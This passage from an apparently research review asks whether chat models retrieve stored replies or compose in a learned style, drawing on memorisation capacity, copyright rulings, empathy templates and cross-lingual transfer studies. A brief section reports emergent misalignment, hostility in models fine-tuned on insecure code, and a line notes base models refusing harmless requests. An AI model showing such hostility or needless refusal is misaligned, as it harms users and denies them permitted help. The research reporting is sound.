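Estimates of capacity clearly depend on what the model has to memorise and how. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 bits with an earlier estimate of about 2, which was based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight when small transformers had to memorise random labels.

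At 3.6 bits per weight, OLMo 2 13B could hold about 47 billion bits. Its fine-tuning set has about 1.3 billion tokens. Even if every token were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the set would contain 22 billion bits, less than half the capacity. Real text is far more predictable. At 3 bits per token, which is plausible for a good model, the set would take up 4 billion bits and would fit even at 0.8 bits per weight. Lack of space therefore doesn't rule out a compressed store of the fine-tuning data.

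The same weights also have to hold whatever the model learned in pretraining, and OLMo 2's pretraining text fills 22.4 terabytes, nearly 4,000 times the estimated capacity. The model can't have kept more than a tiny fraction of that text verbatim. Morris and colleagues found that their models began to generalise when the training data exceeded the models' capacity, and they suggest that a model that can't memorise examples one by one has to share information between them. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses far less data, so the model may memorise a larger share of its examples. But developers go over those examples only a few times, whereas the models in the capacity experiments trained for a million steps, so fine-tuned models may memorise far less than their capacity allows.

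### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

Judges have had to answer a version of this question because copyright law restricts copying. In November 2025, a court in Munich and a court in London reached opposite conclusions.

The Munich case concerned nine German song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, had obtained them from ChatGPT with simple requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos". *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the model and that this counted as reproduction. The court rejected OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words. OpenAI had also argued that GEMA must identify specific data inside the model, but Conventus Law reports that the court did not require this. In effect, the judges relied on the model's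 output instead of a list of its contents.

The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model with JPEG and MP3 files, which also store their contents inexactly. The comparison works well for a famous song that a model reproduces on request, but less well for the model as a whole, because a JPEG decodes only into the picture that someone encoded, while a chat model also produces any amount of text that was not in its training data.

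Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticises the court for treating incidental memorisation as copying. TechnoLlama's legal commentator disagrees with some of the court's language but accepts that there was a reproduction. The commentator explains that a work is reproduced in law if someone can make it perceptible again with suitable tools, and that weights are no different in principle from bits on a hard drive. This standard is looser than the five marks of a store, and the memorisation of nine songs from pretraining is weak evidence about a chatbot's habit of opening with sympathy.

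In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, do not store copies of the photographs used in training. It therefore ruled that the model was not an "infringing copy" under UK law.

Neither ruling has settled the matter. The German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that OpenAI's appeal was pending at the end of July 2026. In *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, MLex expects the appeal to depend on whether memorisation inside a model counts as reproduction. Getty has also appealed, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's attempt to persuade the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable after all.

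## Whether the replies repeat wording or only structure

If a chat model answered by retrieving replies held in its weights, the same sentences should keep turning up in its output. If it has learned a style, its replies should go through the same steps while the words change with the message. Slot-filling, as in ELIZA, falls in between, with fixed wording around a few blanks. Suppose one user has failed an exam and another has lost a job:

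| How the reply comes about | After the failed exam | After the lost job |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | "I'm sorry to hear that. Many people go through this." | The same two sentences |
| Slot-filling | "I'm sorry to hear about your exam. Many people lose sleep over an exam." | "I'm sorry to hear about your job. Many people lose sleep over a job." |
| Fresh composition in a learned style | "I'm sorry you didn't pass. After months of study, anyone would be upset." | "That's awful news about the job. It makes sense that you feel shaken." |

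Every reply here expresses sympathy and then tells the user that the feeling is normal. Someone who compared only these steps would find all three rows equally repetitive, so a study's findings depend on whether it looks for repetition in words, grammar, steps or meaning. A store can hold several versions of a reply, as the pool behind Amazon's chatbot did, but it returns each version word for word.

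### Ten ways of showing empathy

The most detailed study of steps is by Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. They sorted the language of emotional support into ten "tactics" and gave each a letter. Seven of them matter most here:

- emotional expression (X), such as "I'm so sorry to hear that"
- validation (V), which reassures people that their feelings are normal
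- paraphrasing (P), which restates what the person said
- advice (A)
- information (I)
- empowerment (E), which praises the person's character or abilities
- reappraisal (R), which suggests another way to see the situation

The other three are asking questions, offering personal help, and self-disclosure, in which writers mention similar experiences of their own.

In the first study, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered all 101 posts. Human raters marked which words in each reply belonged to which tactic, turning the reply into a string of letters. The second study used 1,000 other posts, a popular Reddit comment on each, and 2,962 replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. This time a language model marked the tactics.

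Gueorguieva and colleagues describe the typical model reply with a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

The caret marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean any one of the letters inside them, a question mark means once or not at all, and a plus sign means once or more. So `[PV]+` matches P, V, PV, VPVP and so on. One of their examples is GPT-4 Turbo's reply to someone whose anger at a video game had led to self-harm:

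| Part of the pattern | What it allows | What it matches in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| `X?` | An optional emotional expression | "I'm really sorry to hear that" |
| `[PV]+` | Paraphrasing and validation, in any order | The user's rage and frustration, and a remark that passion for a game is understandable |
| `[XE]?` | An optional emotional expression or empowerment | "but it's concerning that" |
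| `[AIP]+` | Advice, information and paraphrasing | The extreme reactions and self-harm |
| `[VXER]+` | Validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal | Praise for recognising the problem |
| `[AIP]+` | As above | Time limits, deep breathing and exercise, with reasons for each |
| `[VXER]+` | As above | A reminder that losing is part of learning |
| `[AIP]+` | As above | Suggestions to talk to a friend or a therapist |

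The reply ends with a paragraph that begins "Remember, your well-being is more important than any game." The pattern ends before this paragraph, so it covers 80.8% of the reply.

The next table gives the share of replies that matched the first four parts of the pattern (the opening) and the share that matched the whole pattern. The second figure includes replies that followed the pattern but ended before completing it. The last column gives how much of a matching reply the pattern covered, on average.

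| Writer | Matched the opening | Matched the whole pattern | Share of the reply covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, study 1 | 61.0% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit users, study 2 | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

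The researchers devised the pattern by inspecting the first study's data with the help of a search program, so the figures of 83% to 90% for the first three models are probably too high. The second study's 60% to 83% is a fairer estimate. The first study is better for comparing the models with people, because its human writers were asked to give the best empathic reply they could. Nobody had asked the Reddit users for empathy, and 68.2% of them mentioned their own experiences, which breaks the pattern if it comes early in the reply.

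The pattern also allows the seven tactics to come in any order after the opening, because it alternates between two groups that together contain all seven. After the opening, a reply can fail to fit only if it asks a question, offers personal help or discloses something about the writer. The models seldom did any of these, and in the first study no model disclosed anything about itself. This explains why the models' figures fall by at most seven points between the opening and the whole pattern, while those of the human writers in the first study fall by about twenty. The study is good evidence that the models open their replies in the same way and use a narrow range of tactics, but it hardly tests whether the rest of the reply has a fixed order.

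On a five-point scale for empathy, 500 raters who didn't know who had written each reply gave the models' replies an average of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for replies by the people in the first study.

The letters don't record wording, so "It's understandable to feel passionate" and "You're not overreacting" both count as V. But at least 95% of each model's replies contained a paraphrase of the user's situation, which a complete stored reply could include only by luck. ELIZA did something similar by copying the user's words into a blank, so paraphrasing alone doesn't rule out slot-filling. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn against thinking the replies are the same in every context, "like an automated voicemail message".

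### Repeated grammar

Replies can also share sentence structure. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, use "template" in yet another sense, for a sequence of parts of speech that recurs often in a collection of texts. They find these templates in three steps:

1. Software labels every token in the collection as a determiner, adjective, singular noun and so on, using 36 labels.
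2. It counts every sequence of four to eight labels.
3. The researchers keep the 100 most frequent sequences.

The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but they have the same grammatical structure: determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun.

When models summarised film reviews, on average 95% of their outputs contained at least one template six labels long, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. Part of the gap is due to length, since a longer text has more chances to contain a template. Human summaries had 0.040 templates per word, close to the 0.041 of OLMo-7B and GPT-4o, though Llama-3-70B had 0.151. The gap was also smaller in summaries of medical evidence, a formulaic genre, where 83.3% of the human texts and an average of 88.3% of the models' outputs contained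 a template.

Changing the temperature had almost no effect on how often OLMo-7B used templates in the film summaries. It used one in 97.0% of them with greedy decoding and in 96.6% to 97.4% at temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95. Sampling varies the words, so the grammar seems to be more stable than the wording. The rate was lower, between 71% and 76%, when the model wrote from only a start marker at these temperatures.

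Shaib and colleagues also checked whether OLMo's templates were common in its pretraining data. They report in the abstract that 76% of the templates in model-generated text occur there, against 35% for human-authored text. In the experiment itself, the figures are 75% for OLMo's templates and 34% for random non-template sequences. The second comparison is less impressive, because any sequence frequent in one large body of English is likely to be frequent in another. Still, most of these structures were evidently available to the model before fine-tuning, as we would expect if the style-selection view is right.

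Text that has the same grammar as a training passage but some different words can still be a near-copy of it. When researchers gave OLMo the beginnings of passages that were common in its training data, it sometimes reproduced the rest almost exactly, replacing "shy" with "timid" and "irritation" with "annoyance".

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) used a much more detailed grammar of English to compare opening paragraphs of New York Times articles with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines. The journalists used the widest range of constructions. Chat models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 used a narrower range than base models from 2023. The two groups of models also differed in age and in how they were prompted, so this comparison can't show that fine-tuning caused the narrower range.

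### Overused words and phrases

Some wording does repeat. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had models write 2,000 pieces in response to creative-writing prompts and calculated how much more often each word or phrase occurred than in human writing:

ρ(p) = frequency of p in the model's text / frequency of p in human text

For the open model Gemma 3 12B, the ratio was 85,513 for the name "Elara", 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" and 731 for "voice trembling slightly". The program removes small words such as "against" before counting phrases. Other models had similarly extreme ratios, and models from the same family tended to overuse the same expressions.

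These ratios are easy to misread because they depend on how rarely people use a phrase. If human writers use a phrase once in 100 million words, a model with a ratio of 1,192 uses it about once in 84,000 words, the length of a novel. A model with a store of replies would also repeat whole sentences and paragraphs, but the repeated strings here are names and phrases of a few words, which the model can use in many different stories.

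Paech and colleagues then blocked a model from using phrases it tends to repeat. When the model generates a banned phrase, their software goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. In one example, the alternatives to "Elara" after "Once upon a time, Princess" include "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". With up to 8,000 expressions banned, the software removed all of them, and scores for writing quality rose slightly. The model already had usable alternatives at the same points in the text, whereas a program that depended on stored phrases would have needed replacements.

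The researchers also trained Gemma to avoid the phrases without help from the software. This training removed 83% to 92% of them, and scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by at most about three points. This targeted edit comes close to passing the editing test for a store, though it works by changing the probabilities of competing tokens.

### Asking the same model the same question

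A more direct test for retrieval is to ask one model the same question many times. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, did this with 18 models and 279 open-ended prompts, such as "Write about a pink fluffy alien." They collected at least 30 replies per model to each prompt, at a temperature of 1, and compared pairs of replies on 25 measures. The table converts six of these from distances to similarities:

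| Measure | Same model, same prompt | Different models, same prompt | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Shared runs of up to four words (BLEU) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Longest shared sequence of words (ROUGE-L) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Agreement on whether to use headings | 92% | 60% | 49% |
| Agreement on whether to use a stock opening | 93% | 68% | 64% |
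| Agreement on whether to use a stock closing | 90% | 70% | 67% |

Two replies from the same model to the same prompt were very close in meaning but shared little wording. If the model were retrieving stored replies, its weights would have to hold dozens of differently worded replies about a pink fluffy alien. A lower temperature would have given more overlap, and the average overlap can be low even if a few sentences recur exactly. Even so, retrieval of whole replies seems unlikely to explain so little overlap.

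The last three rows fit the concentration view's prediction that chat models are most repetitive at the start and end of a reply. Whether a reply opens with something like "Great question" or closes with an offer of help depends heavily on the model. But these measures record only whether the reply has such an opening or closing, so a model that alternated between "Sure!" and "Certainly!" would count as perfectly consistent.

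To compare models with each other, Qiu and colleagues use a normalised score based on the average distance D between replies:

N = (D_random − D_between models) / (D_random − D_within a model)

If the score N is 1, two models' replies are as alike as two replies from one model, and if it is 0, they are no more alike than random pairs. The BLEU distance is 0.992 for random pairs, 0.939 for replies from two models and 0.837 for replies from one model, so N is 0.053 / 0.155, or about 0.34. Different models' replies are much more alike in meaning than in wording. Embedding similarity scores 0.905, the highest of the 25 measures, while stock openings and closings score only 0.115 and 0.101.

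In a separate test, eight people rated pairs of replies for similarity of form, which includes layout and sentence construction. Embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with their ratings (correlation 0.14). This is another reason to be careful with the embedding matches between OLMo 2's output and its fine-tuning data.

Qiu and colleagues also compared five families of open models across releases from 2024, 2025 and 2026. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly within models, 17 showed a model's replies becoming more alike. Between models, 14 of the 21 significant changes were increases in difference, and the gap in the use of stock closings grew by 169%. Newer models seem to follow their own patterns more consistently, although size and architecture also changed between releases.

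### One contrast in many wordings

The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers evidence up to 1 October 2026 and reports that comparable measurements of the newest models are sparse. The best-measured habit in these models is probably denying one thing in order to assert another. One example in *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) is "We do not sell products. We build experiences." Another is the claim that something is not a course but a journey of transformation.

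The two sentences are related in the same way in both examples, but the only word the examples share in their original wording is "not". A program that filled blanks in fixed wording would therefore need a separate entry for each.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted uses of the contrasting phrase "rather than". They gave models the titles and abstracts of 400 research papers on language technology and had them write the rest. GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol used the phrase in every paper, and three recent Claude models, tested on 100 of the abstracts, used it in nearly every paper. For abstracts from 2019, GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times per 1,000 words, or about a dozen times in a typical paper, compared with 0.11 times per 1,000 words in the original papers. GPT-4o, an older model, used it no more often than the original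 authors did. The phrase stays the same, but the model has to find two new things to contrast each time. The researchers also found that the GPT papers did not copy text from the originals.

When GPT-6-sol revised its papers in response to a critical review, its use of "rather than" fell slightly, from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, while its use of the form "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. The model's tendency to write contrasts therefore doesn't depend on one form of words. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that a new contrast seldom replaced a deleted "rather than" in the same sentence, so the model wasn't simply exchanging one phrase for the other.

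### Retrieval, slot-filling or fresh composition

The replies are most repetitive in their meaning, their choice of steps and the way they open. Their grammar is also noticeably repetitive, but their wording repeats mostly in short phrases. If the model were retrieving whole replies, the wording would be at least as repetitive as everything else.

Slot-filling fits some parts of a reply much better than it fits the whole. "I'm really sorry to hear that", followed by a restatement of the user's problem, is hard to tell apart from a fixed string with a blank after it. But if whole replies had fixed wording around the blanks, two replies to the same prompt would overlap far more than they do, and banning thousands of favourite phrases should have damaged the text, which it did not. Fresh composition explains both results if the model strongly favours certain phrases and steps.

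The weights might still hold an outline, such as sympathise, restate and advise, which the model fills with new sentences. The model would produce similar replies without an outline if each step made the next one likely. The regular expression can't distinguish these two explanations because it accepts almost any order after the opening. Counting how often each exact sequence of tactics recurs would be a better test, since a single stored outline should make a few sequences far more common than step-to-step tendencies would predict.

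## Whether the pattern carries over to questions the fine-tuning never covered

A program that picks its responses from a store has to use a fallback or return the closest entry when nothing in the store fits the user's message. A rule learned from examples would extend to new cases. Researchers can therefore try to distinguish the two by leaving something out of the fine-tuning data and asking the model about it afterwards.

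A question is "new" here if the fine-tuning didn't cover its subject. The pretraining data included plenty of recipes and travel complaints, so a good answer on a new subject shows only that the habit of answering extends to that subject. The knowledge in the answer may well come from pretraining.

### Training on replies without questions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of this kind in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), using the base models Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. One test removed the questions from the fine-tuning data, another removed nearly all the subjects, and a third skipped fine-tuning altogether. OLMo-7B is the cleaner test because its developers had not deliberately put any instruction data into its pretraining.

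A language model judged each adapted model's replies against those of the same base model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on LIMA's examples. A 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good. Without any adaptation, Llama won 2.4% of the comparisons and OLMo won 4.7%.

In the first experiment, the researchers kept LIMA's 1,030 replies but replaced every prompt with an empty string. Fine-tuning on the replies alone still raised Llama's win rate to 43.3% and OLMo's to 43.7%.

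Hewitt and colleagues suspected that a base model already gives a fitting reply more probability than an unrelated one, but gives text that isn't a reply more probability than either. Suppose that after a question about the color of the sky, a base model gives another question a probability of 1 in 100, "It is blue." 1 in 10,000, and "Preheat the oven." 1 in 10 million. If training makes everything that sounds like a reply about a thousand times as likely, "It is blue." rises to roughly 1 in 10 and overtakes the extra question. "Preheat the oven." rises too, but only to about 1 in 10,000.

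One test measured how often a model gave the right reply to an instruction a higher probability than the reply to some other instruction. The Llama base model did so 80.4% of the time and the version with ordinary fine-tuning 77.4%, so fine-tuning had not improved the matching.

The results are not explained by cues from the words "user" and "assistant" in the chat markup, or by replies that hint at the missing prompt by restating the question at the start. Llama still had a win rate of 41.8% when the neutral labels A and B replaced those words. When the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the 99 such replies they found, OLMo's win rate barely changed, from 43.7% to 43.3%.

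The behaviour in these results cannot come from a table that pairs training prompts with replies, because the training contained no prompts. The models could still have memorised some of the replies, which they saw at least five times each, but a thousand memorised replies would seldom answer a new question.

### Training on one narrow task

LIMA's replies are at least helpful answers, and they cover many subjects. In the second experiment, the researchers restored the prompts and limited the data to a single task.

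| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python code for short requests | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Grade-school maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems for given titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes for named dishes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games for given player ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems explained in prose that the names generally come from geographical features or early settlers. A program that held only poems and returned the closest stored entry would have answered with a poem. The model trained on recipes gave a list with hyphens, the format of its ingredient lists, but it listed states, with Connecticut named after the river and Delaware after Lord De La Warr.

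The model mainly carried over the habit of answering, and much less the style of the training replies. Hewitt and colleagues studied this more closely in a model trained on maths. The more a prompt resembled the maths problems, the more the reply resembled the worked solutions. On most other prompts, the only trace of the training was that the model ended its reply with four hash signs and a number, as every solution in the training data does. One plausible reason is that an answer about state names ends much like an answer about arithmetic but begins very differently. Chat models' closing offers of help could spread across subjects in the same way.

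The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered almost everything with a chess game, perhaps because nearly all games start with one of a few moves. Training on such uniform openings can make the first move so probable that the user's question has little effect on the response. The responses look as if they came from a store with one kind of entry, although the model was still composing the games.

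The researchers chose between 5 and 20 passes over the data, based on how well the model answered general questions. Their results therefore show how far the habit of answering can spread under favourable settings. Longer training might have produced more poems.

### Three rules in place of fine-tuning

If so many kinds of training make a base model answer questions, the necessary change may be simple. For the third experiment, the researchers left Llama's weights alone and wrote the change by hand. At each step, their program multiplies the base model's probability for a token by one that depends on a set of rules:

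p(token) = p_base(token) × p_rules(token) / Z

The rules give tokens scores. A score of s multiplies a token's probability by eˢ, and Z then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

1. **End the reply sooner.** The score of the end marker is 15 × length / 250, where length is the number of tokens so far. After 100 tokens the score is 6, a factor of about 400. If the base model gave the marker a probability of 0.1% at that point, it would rise to about 29%, other things being equal.
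2. **Change fifteen tokens by fixed amounts.** "Should" gets −6, "I" gets −5 and the angle bracket gets −4. The base model tended to repeat the brackets from the chat markup and to use words such as "I" in refusing harmless requests. List markers, heading markers, the line break and the exclamation mark get +1.
3. **Avoid repetition.** Every token that has already occurred in the reply gets −1.5, which cuts its probability to about a fifth.

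With all three rules, Llama's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, slightly above the best result from a single task. It fell to 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third.

One user, who didn't want the other players to take advantage of them, asked how kickball works. The reply began "Sure! Kickball is a lot like baseball" and explained that players use their feet. "Sure!" is a typical chatbot opening, but nobody had fine-tuned this model on any replies, and the second rule only made exclamation marks somewhat more likely.

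The rules are a list of tokens and scores that anyone can read and edit, but the base model writes every sentence. This is strong evidence that a model can behave like a chatbot without a store of replies, but weaker evidence about what fine-tuning does, because a fine-tuned model could produce the same behaviour in a different way. Hewitt and colleagues also adjusted the rules by hand on a set of 56 prompts, and they considered only one of the three sample answers they show, the one about kickball, really good.

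### Traits that spread beyond their subject

The style of the poems was mostly limited to requests for poems, but other traits have spread much further, as ChatGPT's goblins did. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, the hostility of models fine-tuned on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) tested 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights and collected over a million replies. The effect appeared late in training, when the models had almost finished learning the narrow task. In tests with medical data, stopping training early prevented a spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

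Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little training on good examples quickly reversed the damage, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for reply length. A trait can therefore spread to subjects outside the training data, but how far it seems to spread depends on when training stops and on details unrelated to the trait.

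### The same manner in other languages

A reply in Korean can't repeat the wording of an English training example, so training in one language and testing in another rules out the simplest kind of copying. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025), Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 10,000 English prompts and replies, then added up to 5,000 examples in each of four other languages. GPT-4o rated the replies to 200 prompts per language, with a penalty for replies in the wrong language.

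A model with 35 billion weights did almost as well in other languages when fine-tuned on English alone as when fine-tuned on all five languages. For a model with 7 billion weights, adding examples in the other languages narrowed the gap with English by 6.8%, and a few hundred per language were enough to do this. Scores in Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which were in none of the training sets, tended to rise and fall with those in the trained languages.

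These ratings mostly measure how good the replies are, and two models can write equally good replies in different styles. *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024) better shows what carries over. Models trained only on English instructions could give comprehensive, helpful replies in the user's language, but their main weakness outside English was factual accuracy. One would expect this if fine-tuning mainly supplies the form of an answer and the facts come from pretraining, where most languages have less text than English.

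In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a request and write a call to a piece of software. An answer counts only if the function name and every argument are correct. None of the functions in the test occurred in the training data, so stored calls would have been useless. Across 220 training runs on this task and on maths, training in almost any one language improved the results in all the languages.

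Training on a second language as well as English raised the accuracy of function calls by a median of 3.38 points, even in languages that were not in the training data. The benefit was smaller for languages that have little text available and differ greatly from the training languages. The function names stayed in English, which presumably made the transfer easier.

Changes in attitude can also carry over to languages the fine-tuning didn't cover. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), fine-tuning a model on Dolly, a set of general instructions and replies in English, cut its score on a compassion test from 61.9% to 18.7% in Portuguese and from 60.0% to 17.8% in Vietnamese.

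*Chat Vector* (2023) moved the change itself from one model to another. Its method subtracts the weights of the LLaMA 2 base model from those of the chat version, and adds the difference to a copy of the base model that has had further pretraining in another language:

θ_new = θ_other language + (θ_chat − θ_base)

The resulting model follows instructions in that language without any chat training in it. The same numbers that turn an English text predictor into a chat model can have much the same effect in another language, which would be hard to explain if they mainly encoded particular English sentences.

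Deployed models also keep a similar layout across languages. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude answered 12 prompts three times in each of six languages. The share of replies containing lists ranged from 64% to 75% across the languages, and the average length ranged from 205 words in German to 266 in French. But Claude's training presumably included all six languages, so we can't tell from these results whether the layout carried over from one language to another or was learned directly in each.

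Sometimes a pattern carries over where it shouldn't. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models wrote their visible reasoning almost entirely in English even when the maths problems were in Spanish, French or Arabic. The models had evidently learned to use English as part of solving a problem. Fine-tuning the smaller model on about 43,000 solutions in six languages raised the share of reasoning in the problem's language from 39.8% to 99.4%, averaged over five languages other than English.

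Something similar happens within English. According to *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), the base version of OLMo 2 7B matched a user's informal style at a rate of 0.413, which fell to 0.009 after preference training. For British spelling, the rate fell from 0.171 to 0.058. In these cases the pattern is general because the model has become less responsive to how the user writes.

### Answering by the form of the sentence

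A model can also apply a pattern to new sentences for the wrong reason. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether models associate a sentence's grammar with a subject area and then answer based on the grammar. They built a dataset of Wikipedia facts, each linking two names, such as Paris and France. The facts fell into categories such as countries, occupations and genres, and each category had its own sequence of parts of speech.

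A fact about a country could read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France." A fact about a genre would instead say that one thing "evidently shares an established relationship with" another. The researchers kept the wording neutral so that it gave no hint of the subject. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples and had the models supply the second name. This is the accuracy of the largest model, with 13 billion weights, whose earlier training had already made it a chat model:

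| Wording of the test sentence | With its own category's grammar | With another category's grammar |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| A paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the training wording, switching to another category's sentence cut accuracy by 0.54. The drop was 0.51 for the smallest model and 0.41 for the middle one, so increasing model size did not eliminate the problem.

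The most striking result is that using antonyms to reverse the meaning hardly affected the answers as long as the grammar stayed the same. But the antonym version of the sentence about countries says that Paris is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment" with the missing name. Lacking a detachment is close to having a connection, so "France" is a reasonable answer to this sentence.

When the words are random, grammar alone is seldom enough for a model to give the right answer. Shaib and colleagues give the example of a model answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but the largest model they tested got only 13% of such sentences right.

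The neutral wording also makes the large drops less surprising. Every sentence states only that two things are related, so its form is the only clue to which relation the model should supply. When the sentence for countries began with "United Kingdom", the model produced "England", which the researchers counted as wrong because the stored fact was "London". The experiment is good evidence that a model will rely on grammar when the training data make it the best clue, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary fine-tuning data do this.

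The researchers tested this on FlanV2, a collection of tasks in fixed wording that was part of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. When the model judged the mood of tweets, its accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms was 0.85 for sentence forms in the "own category" group and 0.48 for the others. This comparison exaggerates the effect. The researchers had put a form in the first group if the model answered correctly with the form's original wording and in the second if it failed, so one would expect lower scores in the second group whatever the cause.

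Individual replies are easier to interpret. One prompt quoted a tweet by someone looking forward to making art and playing a computer game, and asked which attitude the tweet did *not* express. GPT-4o-mini replied, "The attitude of the bulletin is positive." It ignored the "not" and answered the more usual question of which attitude the tweet did express.

ELIZA made mistakes of this kind all the time, because a keyword set off a rule whatever the rest of the sentence meant. Its mechanism was different, though. Each of ELIZA's patterns either fits a sentence or doesn't, so a nonsense sentence with the right words in the right places would fit perfectly. OLMo 2 mostly failed on nonsense with the right grammar and usually succeeded on paraphrases with the wrong grammar. The model trained on maths used more of the maths style the closer a prompt came to a maths problem. In both cases the response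 depends on how closely the prompt resembles the training examples, which can be in meaning, grammar or both.

It's hard to tell from most messages whether resemblance in form or in meaning matters more, because people usually phrase a recipe question as a request and bad news as a statement. "How do I cook for one now that my husband has died?" would be a better test, since it gives bad news in a request. A chat model that responded mainly to form would begin with something like "Sure! Here are some ideas", while one that responded to meaning would begin with sympathy.

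## Which training stage and which data produce the patterns

A chat model that replies "Sure!" to news of a death could have learned the habit in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or preference training. Researchers can't tell which from its replies, so they need copies of the same model saved after each stage. The Allen Institute for AI published such copies of its Olmo 3 models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used them in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to measure how much output diversity each stage removes. This is an indirect way to look for response patterns, but it shows when a model's replies start to resemble each other.

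### Three ways of training Olmo 3

The researchers compared three lines of models, all trained from the same base model with 7 billion weights:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | About 2.3 million replies with written-out reasoning | About 200,000 pairs of replies | About 105,000 prompts |
| Instruct | Starts from the fine-tuned Think model and adds about 2.2 million replies without the reasoning | About 260,000 pairs | Same method as Think |
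| RL-Zero | None | None | About 105,000 prompts for each main version |

Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the Think line's replies. The Instruct line's replies came from a wider range of sources, including three of OpenAI's models. In both lines, the reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. The six versions of RL-Zero differ in their rewards or in the length of training.

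Each model gave 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks, at a temperature of 0.6. The tasks covered summaries, code, reasoning, instructions, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning, so that they were comparing only final answers, and then measured diversity in four ways:

- For wording, they counted the distinct words and short phrases in the 16 replies, with an adjustment for length.
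- For meaning, they took one minus the average cosine similarity between the replies' embeddings. A score of 0 means that all the replies have the same meaning.
- For logic, another model judged whether sentences in different replies contradicted each other or followed from each other.
- They also estimated how many different replies the 16 amounted to, from 1 if all had the same meaning to 16 if all were unrelated. This uses the same embeddings as the measure of meaning, so it isn't independent evidence.

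### Losses at each stage

The next table gives the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

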